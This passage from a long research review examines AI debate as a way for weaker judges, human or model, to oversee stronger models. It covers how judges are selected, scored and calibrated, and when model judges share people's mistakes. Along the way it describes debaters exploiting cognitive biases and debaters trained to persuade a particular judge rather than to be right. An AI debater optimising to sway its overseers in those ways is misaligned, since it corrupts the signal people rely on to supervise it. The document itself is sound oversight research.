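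The researchers selected annotators by agreement rather than accuracy, deliberately avoiding the use of correct answers. Debate is meant for questions where nobody has an answer key, so a selection method that needs one would be useless there. They later found that ranking the annotators by accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by agreement.

Selecting annotators who agree with each other raises the highest agreement rate a predictor can reach. Suppose that 22 of 30 annotators give the majority view 90% of the time and the other eight give it 60% of the time. A predictor that always gives the majority view agrees with the full group 82% of the time. Removing the eight raises its agreement rate to 90% without changing the predictor or the debates. This is an improvement if the eight were careless, and Khan and colleagues' accuracy check suggests that the outliers in their reading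 task were mostly making mistakes. On a question about what a government ought to do, the same filter could remove people who read carefully and disagreed, and there would be no answer key to check for this.

Papers should therefore also report how often the predictor agrees with the judges who were filtered out, at least on a sample. Otherwise, a claim that the predictor agrees with human judges covers only the judges who agree with each other.

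How a panel reaches its verdict also matters. Carro and colleagues had small groups of people discuss a debate for three to ten minutes and found that discussion barely changed their accuracy, while independent votes weighted by confidence did best. Their panels of language models showed strong conformity. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority changed its verdict during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%.

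Judges in the minority switched to the majority's verdict more often when they were right (26% of the time) than when they were wrong (18%). In panels of seven drawn from five different models, the pattern reversed, with judges switching 11% of the time when they were right and 28% when they were wrong. People may behave differently, but recording each person's verdict before any discussion is an easy precaution. After discussion the votes are no longer independent, and three matching verdicts may contain little more information than one.

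Panel members must also read the same debate. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, several people answered each question, but each read a separately generated transcript. Pooling their votes raised accuracy, but Khan and colleagues couldn't tell whether this cancelled out the judges' mistakes or the debaters'. Because the transcripts differed, disagreement between two of these judges doesn't measure how much people disagree about a single transcript.

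### Judges who begin with different beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, deliberately chose judges who disagreed about COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. The study used 121 claims about the disease that experts had checked against journal articles. Judges decided whether a claim was true or false at the start, and again after three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, all played by GPT-4o.

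Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about the same amount, from 64% to 71% for mainstream judges and from 62% to 69% for sceptics. Consultancy raised sceptics' accuracy from 59% to 64% but lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63% to 56%.

Rahman and colleagues then used GPT-4o as the judge, with and without a persona. The personas matched the study's participants in age, gender, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs. The table shows how often GPT-4o agreed with the human judges.

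| | All judges | Mainstream | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, no persona | 67.9% | 65.5% | 70.4% |
| Debate, persona | 66.1% | 67.2% | 64.8% |
| Consultancy, no persona | 52.2% | 53.7% | 50.7% |
| Consultancy, persona | 64.7% | 67.4% | 62.0% |

The personas brought the model's judgments much closer to people's in consultancy but not in debate. In debate, its agreement with the sceptics fell, although the personas should have improved that agreement most. Yet the personas made the model more accurate in debates. It was right 70% of the time without a persona, about the same as the human judges, and 77% to 79% of the time with one.

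Some of the agreement arises because both judges are often right. If a person and a model were each right 70% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on about 58% of claims. The model without a persona agreed with people about ten points more often than that. The persona judges were more accurate, so their expected agreement is 61%, and they exceeded it by only about five points. So the personas seem to have made the model share fewer of people's particular mistakes. Rahman and colleagues see persona judges as promising supervisors, which is reasonable given their accuracy, but in debates these judges were poor imitations of the people they were modelled on.

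A belief written into a prompt can also be cruder than one that a person holds. A person who distrusts vaccines, for example, may have ordinary views on how well cloth masks work. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief about a topic, it was right about specific claims 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards. Rahman and colleagues' sceptics were right 62% of the time before hearing any argument. The comparison is loose, because Carro and colleagues wrote their claims so that the false belief pointed to the wrong answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), which used only a model to judge debates on subjective questions, lists as a limitation that a model may not replicate human judgment where prior beliefs matter.

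### Noise and lasting disagreement

When people split 60–40 on a debate, the split can mean several things. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate real differences in how people interpret a task from lapses of attention and from the effect of forcing a single choice on someone who finds more than one answer reasonable. Applied to a proposer-critic debate, all of these could produce the same vote:

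- Everyone would accept the answer after careful reading, but the transcript is confusing and 40% of readers slip.
- Everyone thinks that accepting and rejecting are both defensible, and 60% happen to pick acceptance.
- 60% think that only acceptance is defensible, and 40% think that only rejection is.

The majority label is "accept" in all three cases. A predictor that outputs 0.6 preserves more information than the label, but it doesn't distinguish the cases either.

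Two extra questions would show why human judges disagree about a debate. Asking people to mark every verdict they consider reasonable, which Guerdan and colleagues call response set elicitation, identifies debates where both verdicts are defensible. Asking the same people for their verdict again, after they have had time to forget the debate, separates random mistakes from settled disagreement. If each reader independently makes a mistake 40% of the time, readers repeat their own verdict only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while readers with a settled disagreement nearly always repeat theirs.

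The difference affects which automated judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial language models rate online comments for toxicity, a task on which reasonable people disagree. When they selected a model the usual way, by its agreement with a single label per comment, it performed about a third worse than the model they selected after allowing for several defensible ratings.

More judges per debate are a good remedy for noise, because slips cancel out. They do nothing for a difference of values except make the majority label look more certain. Suppose that everyone agrees on 60 out of 100 debates. On the other 40, a group with 70% of the people always votes one way for reasons of value, and the remaining 30% always vote the other way. A predictor that follows the majority has these agreement rates:

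- with the majority label of a large panel: 100%
- with a randomly chosen person: 88%
- with a member of the larger group: 100%
- with a member of the smaller group: 60%

If the disagreement in the 40 debates were only noise, with each person giving the majority view 70% of the time, the rate with a randomly chosen person would also be 88%, but it would be 88% for everyone. The majority label and the overall rate are the same in both situations. To find the smaller group, researchers have to record which judge gave each verdict and check whether the same people dissent together. Recording judges' relevant beliefs beforehand, as Rahman and colleagues did, makes the groups easier to find and keeps researchers from drawing them to fit the results.

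Calderon and colleagues accept that their test is poorly suited to such questions and call for other methods where disagreement is a feature of the task. A predictor given each judge's group could exceed the 88% ceiling by predicting each group's verdict separately. But training gives each debater one reward per debate, so somebody still has to decide, on grounds other than an agreement rate, whether that reward should follow the larger group, an average of the groups or neither.

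## Agreeing with people and being right

A predictor that faithfully reproduces human verdicts also reproduces their mistakes. On questions with a known answer, researchers can measure how often the predictor is right, how often people are right, and how often the two agree. Many studies of debate report only the accuracies, which are usually consistent with a wide range of agreement rates.

### How accuracy limits agreement

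Let r be the predictor's accuracy, h the human judge's accuracy and a their agreement rate. If a debate has two possible verdicts, one of them correct, the predictor and the human judge agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, because there is only one wrong verdict to choose.

If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on a share rh of the debates. Let c be the amount by which the real share differs from this:

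P(both right) = rh + c.

Statisticians call c the covariance of the two judges' being correct. It is positive when they tend to be right on the same debates and wrong on the same debates. The shares for the four possible cases (both right, both wrong, only the predictor right, only the person right) must add up to 1, so

P(both wrong) = 1 − r − h + P(both right) = (1 − r)(1 − h) + c.

Adding the two shares gives the agreement rate:

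a = rh + (1 − r)(1 − h) + 2c.

In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 debates, for example, GPT-4o without a persona agreed with people about ten percentage points more often than it would have if its mistakes were unrelated to theirs, so c is about 0.05.

The accuracies also limit how large or small c can be. The judges can't both be right more often than the less accurate one is right, and if r + h is more than 1, they must both be right on at least r + h − 1 of the debates. Putting these limits into the equation gives

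|r + h − 1| ≤ a ≤ 1 − |r − h|.

The upper limit is more useful. If one judge is 20 percentage points more accurate than the other, they must disagree on at least 20% of debates. This limit still holds with three or more possible answers, but the equation doesn't, because two judges can then both be wrong and still disagree.

### What 88% and 76% leave open

In the reading task, Khan and colleagues found that human judges of debates were right 88% of the time and prompted judges were right 76% of the time. The table also gives their results for consultancy and for judges who saw only the question and the two answers. The last two columns apply the equation and its limits, assuming that both accuracies hold for the same set of cases.

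| | People | Prompted judge | Agreement if mistakes are unrelated | Possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 60% | 48% | 50% | 8–88% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% | 52% | 32–76% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% | 70% | 64–88% |

If the person misjudges 12 of 100 debates and the model misjudges 24, how often they agree depends on how many mistakes they share. If the model also makes all 12 of the person's mistakes, they disagree only on the model's other 12 and agree on 88 debates. If they share no mistakes, they disagree on 36 and agree on 64. The published accuracies are consistent with either case.

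Khan and colleagues also ran GPT-4-Turbo on the transcripts that people had judged, so they could have narrowed the range. The main text and appendices give accuracy, calibration and position bias for both kinds of judge, but not how often the two agreed on the same debate.

They read every transcript on which a person chose the wrong answer and recorded the causes, sometimes several for one verdict. In 67% of the wrong verdicts on debates, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations. In 26%, it was almost impossible to demonstrate the correct answer with quotations. A model would read the same weak case, so it would probably make many of the same mistakes, which would push agreement above 70%. But in 25% of the wrong verdicts the judge was inattentive, and in 4% the judge meant to choose the other answer. There is no reason to expect a model to repeat those mistakes.

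Some evidence also suggests that different things persuade people and models. Khan and colleagues used the Elo system from chess to rate debaters by how often they won before model judges. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 were 139 points apart on this scale, yet human judges did about equally well whichever model debated. Agreement a little above 70% is therefore only a reasonable guess.

The table also shows why agreement rates from different experiments are hard to compare. The agreement expected from unrelated mistakes rises from 50% in the first row to 70% in the last, only because both judges are right more often. Better debaters can have the same effect. Khan and colleagues found that model judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. A predictor's agreement with people could therefore rise after a change of debaters, even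 if the predictor were no better at modelling people.

### From agreement back to accuracy

Suppose now that a study reports the agreement rate and the human accuracy but not the predictor's accuracy. The upper limit, rearranged, says that the two accuracies can't differ by more than the disagreement rate:

h − (1 − a) ≤ r ≤ h + (1 − a).

If a predictor agrees 90% of the time with human judges who are right 60% of the time, its accuracy is between 50% and 70%. Out of 100 debates, the judges are right on 60, and the predictor disagrees with them on ten. In each disagreement, exactly one of the two verdicts is right. If the predictor is right in all ten, it is right on 70 debates overall. If the judges are right in all ten, the predictor is right on only 50, which is no better than chance.

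Let q be the share of disagreements in which the predictor is right. Then

r = h + (1 − a)(2q − 1).

The predictor is more accurate than people only if it is right in more than half of the cases where they disagree. The size of its lead also depends on how often they disagree. At 98% agreement, the predictor can't be more than two percentage points better or worse than the people it was compared with, so its accuracy depends almost entirely on theirs, and a predictor that always agrees with unreliable judges is just as unreliable as they are.

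Kappa doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't depend on which verdicts are right. If the same bad argument fools both judges, they agree more often than chance and kappa goes up.

### An experiment in which people improved and most models didn't

Carro and colleagues report the accuracy of people and of many prompted judges on the same debates. For each of ten topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life, they wrote ten pairs of specific claims, each with one true claim and one false. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Before reading anything, people said which of two general statements about the topic they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that they don't. Carro and colleagues kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal, so starting accuracy near or below 50% is partly a result of the design.

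The 507 human decisions came from five experiments. In the main one, 92 people chose between two specific claims, read a debate about them and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. About 21% of them switched from the wrong claim to the right one, and 4% switched the other way. Most of the gain came from people with a false general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. Accuracy among the others rose from 62% to 70%.

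Consultancy didn't help. The accuracy of the 80 people in that experiment went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The two groups started ten points apart, so comparing their changes in accuracy is safer than comparing their final accuracies. The change was 19 points better with debate, with a margin of error of about 17 points, so debate seems to have helped more, though the size of its advantage is very uncertain. The final accuracy of 57.6% after debate also has a margin of error of about ten points, so the people in that group may not have done better than guessing.

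In another experiment, 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues still see this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related claims.

Combining human judges produced the highest accuracies. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The majority verdict was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards, and weighting votes by confidence gave 45.8% and 65.3%. Among people who discussed a debate in small groups, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read it and was 62.2% after the discussion. When one person deliberated with two language models, the person's accuracy rose from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and to 57.1% after the discussion, but neither change was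 significant.

The results for prompted judges were mixed. The table shows the models that received no instruction about what to believe. The last column gives the range of possible agreement rates between each model and the 92 people, if the accuracies held on identical debates.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Possible agreement with people after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
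| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 54–62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 49–66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 48–67% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 42–73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 37–79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 20–95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 16–99% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | 5–90% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The larger models probably knew many of the answers from training, which left little for a debate to add. The small models were very sensitive to the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83% of the time when the true claim's argument came first and 42% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 did no better with debate than with consultancy, where its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%.

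Carro and colleagues also told models to hold a general belief, true half of the time and false the other half, to make their starting point more like people's. Debate then raised the accuracy of GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9% and of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%, but made little difference to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. Panels of models gained less than panels of people. With three copies of Claude, the debate raised the accuracy of majority voting from 50.5% to 53.8% and of confidence-weighted voting from 52.5% to 55.3%, but neither gain was significant. Requiring the copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, and panels of seven were not reliably better than panels of three. The exception was a panel of seven drawn from different models, whose members improved from 58.3% to 64.3% by discussing the debate.

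Carro and colleagues don't report how often a model and a person gave the same verdict on the same debate. That rate can't be calculated from these accuracies, but they do limit how high it could be. Gemini 3 Flash was right on 96% of debates and people were right on 57.6%, so they can't have agreed on more than 62%. Gemma was right slightly less than half the time, but could have agreed with people on up to 90% of debates. Researchers who chose a judge by its agreement with these people could therefore choose the least accurate one.

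### When a critic improves the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines when a debate makes a prompted judge more accurate. It uses proposer-critic debates about programming problems and about ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. In each of five pairings, a stronger model plays both proposer and critic and a weaker one judges. The baseline is a form of consultancy in which the proposer defends its own answer. Judges are scored by macro-F1, which gives acceptances and rejections equal weight.

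| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes are indistinguishable from zero. The first shrinks to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge, mainly because that prompt improves the judge's performance when there is no critic, so the sizes of these gains are rough estimates. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the share of correct answers it rejected stayed about the same.

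Two conditions held in the successful pairings and failed in the others. The critic had to be better at recognising wrong answers than the judge was on its own. It wasn't enough for the debater to be better at checking solutions than at producing them, because that was true in all five pairings. The judge also had to check the critic's objection by working through the problem, instead of summarising what each side had said. In a review of correct verdicts, judges in the successful pairings had done such checking 78–100% of the time. With a critic, the figure fell from 67–82% to 16–31% for gpt-oss-20B and from 61–67% to 25–53% for Qwen3-4B.

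Both conditions failed in the two unsuccessful pairings, so these five pairings can't show what happens when only one condition holds. The explanation is still plausible, and a team could check both conditions before relying on a debate. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Adding rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairings.

This study had no human judges, so it doesn't show whether the better judges became more like people. It does suggest one way that model and human judges could come to make the same mistakes. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's, and most of the critic's errors were failures to object to a wrong answer. A judge that relies on the critic will tend to miss the errors the critic misses. A person reading the same transcript may miss them too, and then the two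 judges agree on a wrong answer because the critic didn't object to it.

### Agreement through shared mistakes

Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, give a clear example of models agreeing on the wrong verdict. They analysed 4,000 replies that eight systems had written in debates with a simulated user for a 2025 competition in automated debating. The official annotations recorded whether each reply said the right amount, was truthful and well supported, was relevant, and was clear. These four criteria are based on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for conversation. Six large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had scored the same replies.

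In one debate, the user argued that the Earth is not flat, and the system was supposed to argue back. Instead, it gave more evidence that the Earth is round. The official annotators marked the reply as failing all four criteria, while all six models marked it as meeting all four.

The models' scores correlated strongly, especially between models from the same company. The average correlation was 0.84 between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.77 between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. But the models matched the official annotations poorly on quality, the criterion that covers truth and support, with F1 scores between 0.21 and 0.29. The competition's baseline scored 0.38, apparently by accepting every reply, since it missed none of the good ones.

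Miyaguchi and Johnston then tried to estimate each judge's accuracy without the official annotations, using a statistical model that treats judges as noisy voters and compares their votes with one another. The method mostly measured how typical each judge was. With only the six large models and some simple text measures as voters, it ranked the debating systems exactly as the models' average scores did. A version with more judges, which allowed for similarities between related ones, produced a ranking of judges that only weakly matched the official one, with a rank correlation of 0.29 for quality and 0.08 for clarity, where 1 would be a perfect match.

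The study has limits as evidence about debate. The models rated single replies instead of choosing a winner, and the criteria are vague enough for sensible judges to apply them differently. All six models also received the same prompt, which called every reply a "counter-argument". This may have led them to assume that the reply about the round Earth opposed the user, in which case the prompt partly caused their shared mistake. But researchers usually give all their judges the same instructions, so shared mistakes of this kind are realistic.

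Khan and colleagues' results also suggest that repeated votes from one model add little independent information. Taking the majority of three votes by GPT-4-Turbo on a debate raised accuracy by about four points, and further votes didn't help. Combining up to six human votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. The comparison favors people because their votes came from different transcripts, while the model voted repeatedly on one. Still, a model that misreads an argument will often misread it the same way when asked again.

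People and predictors can also make the same mistakes, because they read the same misleading transcripts and because the predictor learned from people's verdicts. Both effects raise c in the equation. A second predictor trained on the same verdicts is therefore a poor check.

### Disagreement because the predictor is right

A predictor can also agree with people less often because it avoids their mistakes. Suppose people are right on 80% of debates and two predictors each agree with them on 85%. If the first predictor is right in every disagreement and the second is wrong in every one, their accuracies are 95% and 65%. The agreement rate doesn't reflect this 30-point difference.

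The first kind of predictor is plausible even when all its training labels are human verdicts. If people's mistakes are mostly slips, a predictor that learns the usual verdict will be right on many debates where an individual slips. But if a misleading style of argument regularly fools people, the predictor will learn the same mistake. Khan and colleagues tested training on correct answers instead, using GPT-3.5-Turbo and 569 debates between people. The model became a more accurate judge when it was trained to output the correct answer, but a less accurate one when it was trained to imitate human judges' written reasoning. They suspect that the model was bad at deliberating, so the result doesn't show that training on people's verdicts alone would have lowered its accuracy.

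When there is an answer key, researchers can easily tell the two kinds of predictor apart by taking the debates on which the predictor and the person disagree and counting how often each was right. Without a key, they need a better judgment than either verdict. They can give the disputed debates to reviewers who have the hidden text or the relevant expertise, plenty of time and no information about which verdict came from the predictor. These reviewers should also be free to say that neither verdict is clearly right. Using another language model as the reviewer is risky because it may share the predictor's mistakes and therefore favor its verdicts.

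Asking the original judges to reconsider is cheaper but less conclusive. Many will correct a careless mistake on a second reading, but if the transcript itself is misleading, they may confidently repeat the mistake, which will look like evidence against the predictor.

In an invented example, a predictor and a person disagree on 80 of 400 debates. Reviewers with the full text side with the predictor on 50 of these and with the person on 30. The predictor is therefore right on 20 more debates than the person, a lead of 5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 4.4. The reviewers needed to check only a fifth of the debates, because those on which the two judges agree can't affect the difference between their accuracies.

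The debates on which the two judges agree do affect how accurate each judge is. Suppose the reviewers also check a random 100 of the 320 agreements and find that both judges were wrong on ten. That suggests about 32 shared mistakes, compared with about 13 if the judges' errors were unrelated. The predictor is then right on about 84.5% of the 400 debates and the person on about 79.5%. If the reviewers had checked only the disagreements, they would have seen that the predictor was more accurate than the person, but missed the roughly 32 debates on which it rewarded the wrong side and the person agreed.

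## Matching a judge's confidence and ranking of debaters

A verdict has only two values, but the reward in debate training is usually a probability. Two predictors can give the same verdict on every debate, and so have the same agreement rate with people, but assign different probabilities, so training on them can produce different debaters.

Suppose a debater writes two alternative speeches for the same side. One predictor gives it a 95% chance of winning with the first speech and 60% with the second. Another gives 56% and 52%. Under both predictors, the debater is the likely winner with either speech, and the first speech scores higher. Under the rule that Arnesen and colleagues use to turn a score difference into a training target, the first predictor's scores train the debater to prefer the first speech with a probability of 0.92. The second predictor's scores set a target of only 0.57,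 which is close to the 0.5 that would mean no preference.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in the ordinary training of chatbots in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They measure how much rewards vary across a model's likely outputs by the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two outputs drawn at random. They prove that low variance makes training slow, no matter how accurately the reward model ranks the outputs. In one experiment, they built a reward model that ranked every pair of outputs correctly but gave them similar scores. A language model trained with it improved more slowly than with reward models that ranked only about 59–66% of pairs of the model's own outputs correctly.

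Accuracy still matters, because with an inaccurate reward model the true quality of the outputs eventually stalls or falls. The proof also covers a different training method from the one Arnesen and colleagues use, so it is a reason for caution about debate but doesn't establish the same result there. One corollary is that a reward model that separates one language model's outputs well may give another model's outputs nearly equal scores. A predictor that distinguishes good from bad speeches early in training may therefore stop doing so once the debaters change.

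### Calibration, Brier score and log loss

A predictor is calibrated to human verdicts if people choose debater A in 80% of the debates where it gives A a probability of 0.8, and likewise for every other probability. Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They group the debates by the predictor's confidence in its own verdict, find the gap in each group between its average confidence and how often people agreed with it, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a predictor is 90% confident on 60 debates and people agree with it on 48 (80%), and it is 60% confident on another 40 and people agree on 26 (65%), the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

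Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If people choose A half of the time, a predictor that always answers 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and useless as a reward. The Brier score and log loss also take account of whether the predictor can tell debates apart. The Brier score is the average of

(p − y)²,

where p is the probability given to A and y is 1 if the person chose A and 0 otherwise. If the person chose A, a prediction of 0.8 scores 0.04 and a prediction of 0.2 scores 0.64. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25. Log loss, the quantity that reward predictors minimise in training, punishes misplaced certainty much harder. When a predictor gives the losing side 0.99 instead of 0.9, its Brier score on that debate rises from 0.81 to 0.98, while its log loss doubles from 2.30 to 4.61.

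Here are three invented predictors that each agree with people on 80 of 100 debates.

| Confidence in its own verdict | Agreement rate | Calibration error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every debate | 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 99% on every debate | 80% | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| 95% on 60 debates (57 matches), 57.5% on 40 (23 matches) | 80% | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 |

The first and third are both perfectly calibrated, but only the third distinguishes a clear win from a narrow one. The first gives every win the same reward.

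Both scores are proper, so a predictor gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. If 70% of people would choose A, a prediction of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, the lowest possible. A prediction of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.25, the same as a prediction of 0.5, even though A is still the more likely choice. A Brier score of 0.20 can therefore be excellent on debates that divide people and poor on debates where most people agree, so interpreting it requires knowing how much people disagree.

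### Confidence about what people choose, or about what is true

The same formulas work with the correct answer in place of the human verdict, and the two versions can give opposite results. If 90% of readers choose the wrong answer, a predictor that gives that answer a probability of 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.09 against their votes, which is the lowest possible, but 0.81 against the correct answer.

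The majority verdict is a third possible target, but a bad one for measuring calibration. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) used a dataset in which 100 people had each labelled every item. A classifier that output the exact share of votes for each label always matched the majority, but its calibration error was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary language model. It counted as underconfident only because its probabilities reflected people's disagreement. A perfect predictor of votes would have the same problem in debates that split readers 70–30. It would give the majority's choice a probability of 70% and match the majority every time, so its calibration error would be 0.30.

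Baan and colleagues recommend comparing the predicted and actual shares of votes item by item. With two possible verdicts, the error is the difference between the predicted and actual shares for one of them, so a prediction of 0.8 on a debate that splits people 65–35 is off by 0.15. This comparison needs many votes per debate, which is expensive, but it can expose errors that cancel out in a summary statistic. A standard correction that makes all of a model's probabilities less extreme cut the language model's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance from the real vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

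When a human judge votes for debater A with 70% confidence, she is estimating the chance that A is right, not the share of readers who would agree with her. Michael and colleagues scored judges by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round, so honest estimates earned the best expected score. Even so, judges who were at least 95% confident after a debate between people were right only 88% of the time. Judges' final judgments had a calibration error of 0.11 in these debates and 0.17 in consultancies with people.

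Rahman and colleagues found that reading a debate about COVID-19 improved people's Brier score against the correct answers from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than three of these four scores. Liu and colleagues studied debates in which one side exploited a known cognitive bias. Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were somewhat more likely to have chosen the side that the bias favoured. A predictor that reproduced this confidence would give some of its largest rewards for manipulation.

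### Training GPT-4-Turbo on verdicts and confidence

Arnesen and colleagues needed a judge whose probabilities they could use directly as rewards. The untrained GPT-4-Turbo would have been a poor choice, partly because it sided with consultants too often. Its probabilities for the two debaters' names also clustered near 0 and 1, so a decent speech and a much better one could receive almost the same reward. Such overconfidence is common in prompted judges. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) reports that a simple classifier trained on a judge's internal activity gives better-calibrated confidence than asking the judge for a percentage or sampling several answers.

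Training on people's verdicts and stated confidence spread the model's probabilities out. The probability it gave to a debater's name was better calibrated than the percentage it wrote, plausibly because the name in each label is the human verdict. Training therefore fits the name's probability to how often people choose that side, as with any reward predictor, whereas the written percentage only imitates what people say about their own certainty.

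For the consultancies from Khan and colleagues' study, Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge model on only the first round of speeches, but had to use human judgments made after the third round as labels. They defend this on the grounds that later judgments are more accurate and that the trained judge was almost ideally calibrated. This is a good defence if the aim is a judge that finds the right answer, but a weaker one if the aim is to predict a person's verdict on a given transcript, because the model was learning the verdicts of people who had read more than it had.

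Arnesen and colleagues seem to have cared mainly about whether the judge got the right answer. They wanted it to start from the fact that a consultant is right half the time, and they report that training made the judge more accurate and better calibrated on held-out transcripts. They don't report how often it gave the same verdict as a person on those transcripts. About one label in ten was wrong, so a judge that imitated the labels perfectly would have been right about 90% of the time.

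They also tested how much the size of the reward matters. In one version of the training, the better of two speeches counted as preferred, whether the judge's confidence in them differed by 1 point or 50. Three other versions used the size of the difference, measured in probability, in the logarithm of the probability, or in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). In log odds, moving the judge from 50% to 90% counts as much as moving it from 90% to 98.8%, while in plain probability the first step counts more than four times as much.

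Debaters trained on the logarithm or the log odds of the judge's probability beat those trained only on which speech the judge preferred, in 67% and 71% of debates respectively. Both lost narrowly to debaters trained on the plain probability. The judge's confidence therefore added useful training information beyond its choice of the better speech. But the same judge supplied the reward and decided these debates, so the win rates measure how well debaters learned to persuade that judge.

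### What the debaters learned

Training against this judge made the debater win more often. Its estimated win rate against an average opponent from the same training run rose from 31% to 67%, and the final version beat the initial one 82.5% of the time. The judge also became more accurate, although the training did not reward debaters for the judge's accuracy. On 433 questions not in the training data, the judge was right 4 percentage points more often when two copies of the final debater argued than when two copies of the initial one did. The final debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words, which gave the judge, who couldn't see the story, more of its text to judge from.

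Consultants became more persuasive too. The judge accepted the initial consultant's answer 36% of the time and the final consultant's 50% of the time, but the judge's accuracy showed no clear trend. The final consultant used fewer quotations, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

Consultants are right half of the time by design, so the 36% means that a judge trained to remove a bias in their favour was now biased against this one. Arnesen and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the judge had learned from consultancies with people and GPT-4-Turbo, not with the much smaller Llama 3 model. A judge that is well calibrated on one set of speakers may need to be checked again on another.

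Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time with debate, 75% with two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and 68% with one consultant. It was as accurate after one-turn debates, which leave no room for rebuttal, as after two-turn debates. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from showing the judge evidence for both sides, and rebuttal, which is supposed to expose lies, had little visible effect.

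### The 2023 experiment at Anthropic

Arnesen and colleagues describe their study as the first to show that training language models to win debates makes a judge more accurate. They say an earlier attempt at Anthropic in 2023 found no significant increase. But in a slide from *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman reports that judge accuracy in the Anthropic work rose from 73% to 78% during training.

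Both statements are right, because they concern different training. The Anthropic researchers trained the judge and the debaters, all versions of Claude 2, at the same time. The debaters learned to win, and the judge learned to give the correct answers to reading questions from the QuALITY dataset. The judge's accuracy, averaged over debaters of every strength, rose from 73.1% before training to 74.7% after 25 steps and 77.7% after 50, which shows that the judge improved. When the researchers held the judge fixed and compared stronger debaters with weaker ones, they saw no strong effect on its accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues found a gain of 4 points in the same kind of comparison.

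The judge had learned something about arguments, not just memorised answers. A control model trained on the same questions without the arguments stayed at about 67% on new questions. But each debater made only one statement, without seeing the other's, so the experiment could not test rebuttal.

The same slide describes language models as "likely a good proxy for humans during training" when used as judges, but gives no comparison with people. This judge was trained on correct answers, so its training did not push it towards human verdicts where those were wrong. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest as evidence about reward predictors.

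### Agreeing on who is better

Two judges can also agree about which debaters are better overall. To measure this, researchers calculate each debater's win rate under each judge, then the correlation between the two sets of win rates. A Pearson correlation of 1 means the win rates lie exactly on a rising straight line when plotted against each other.

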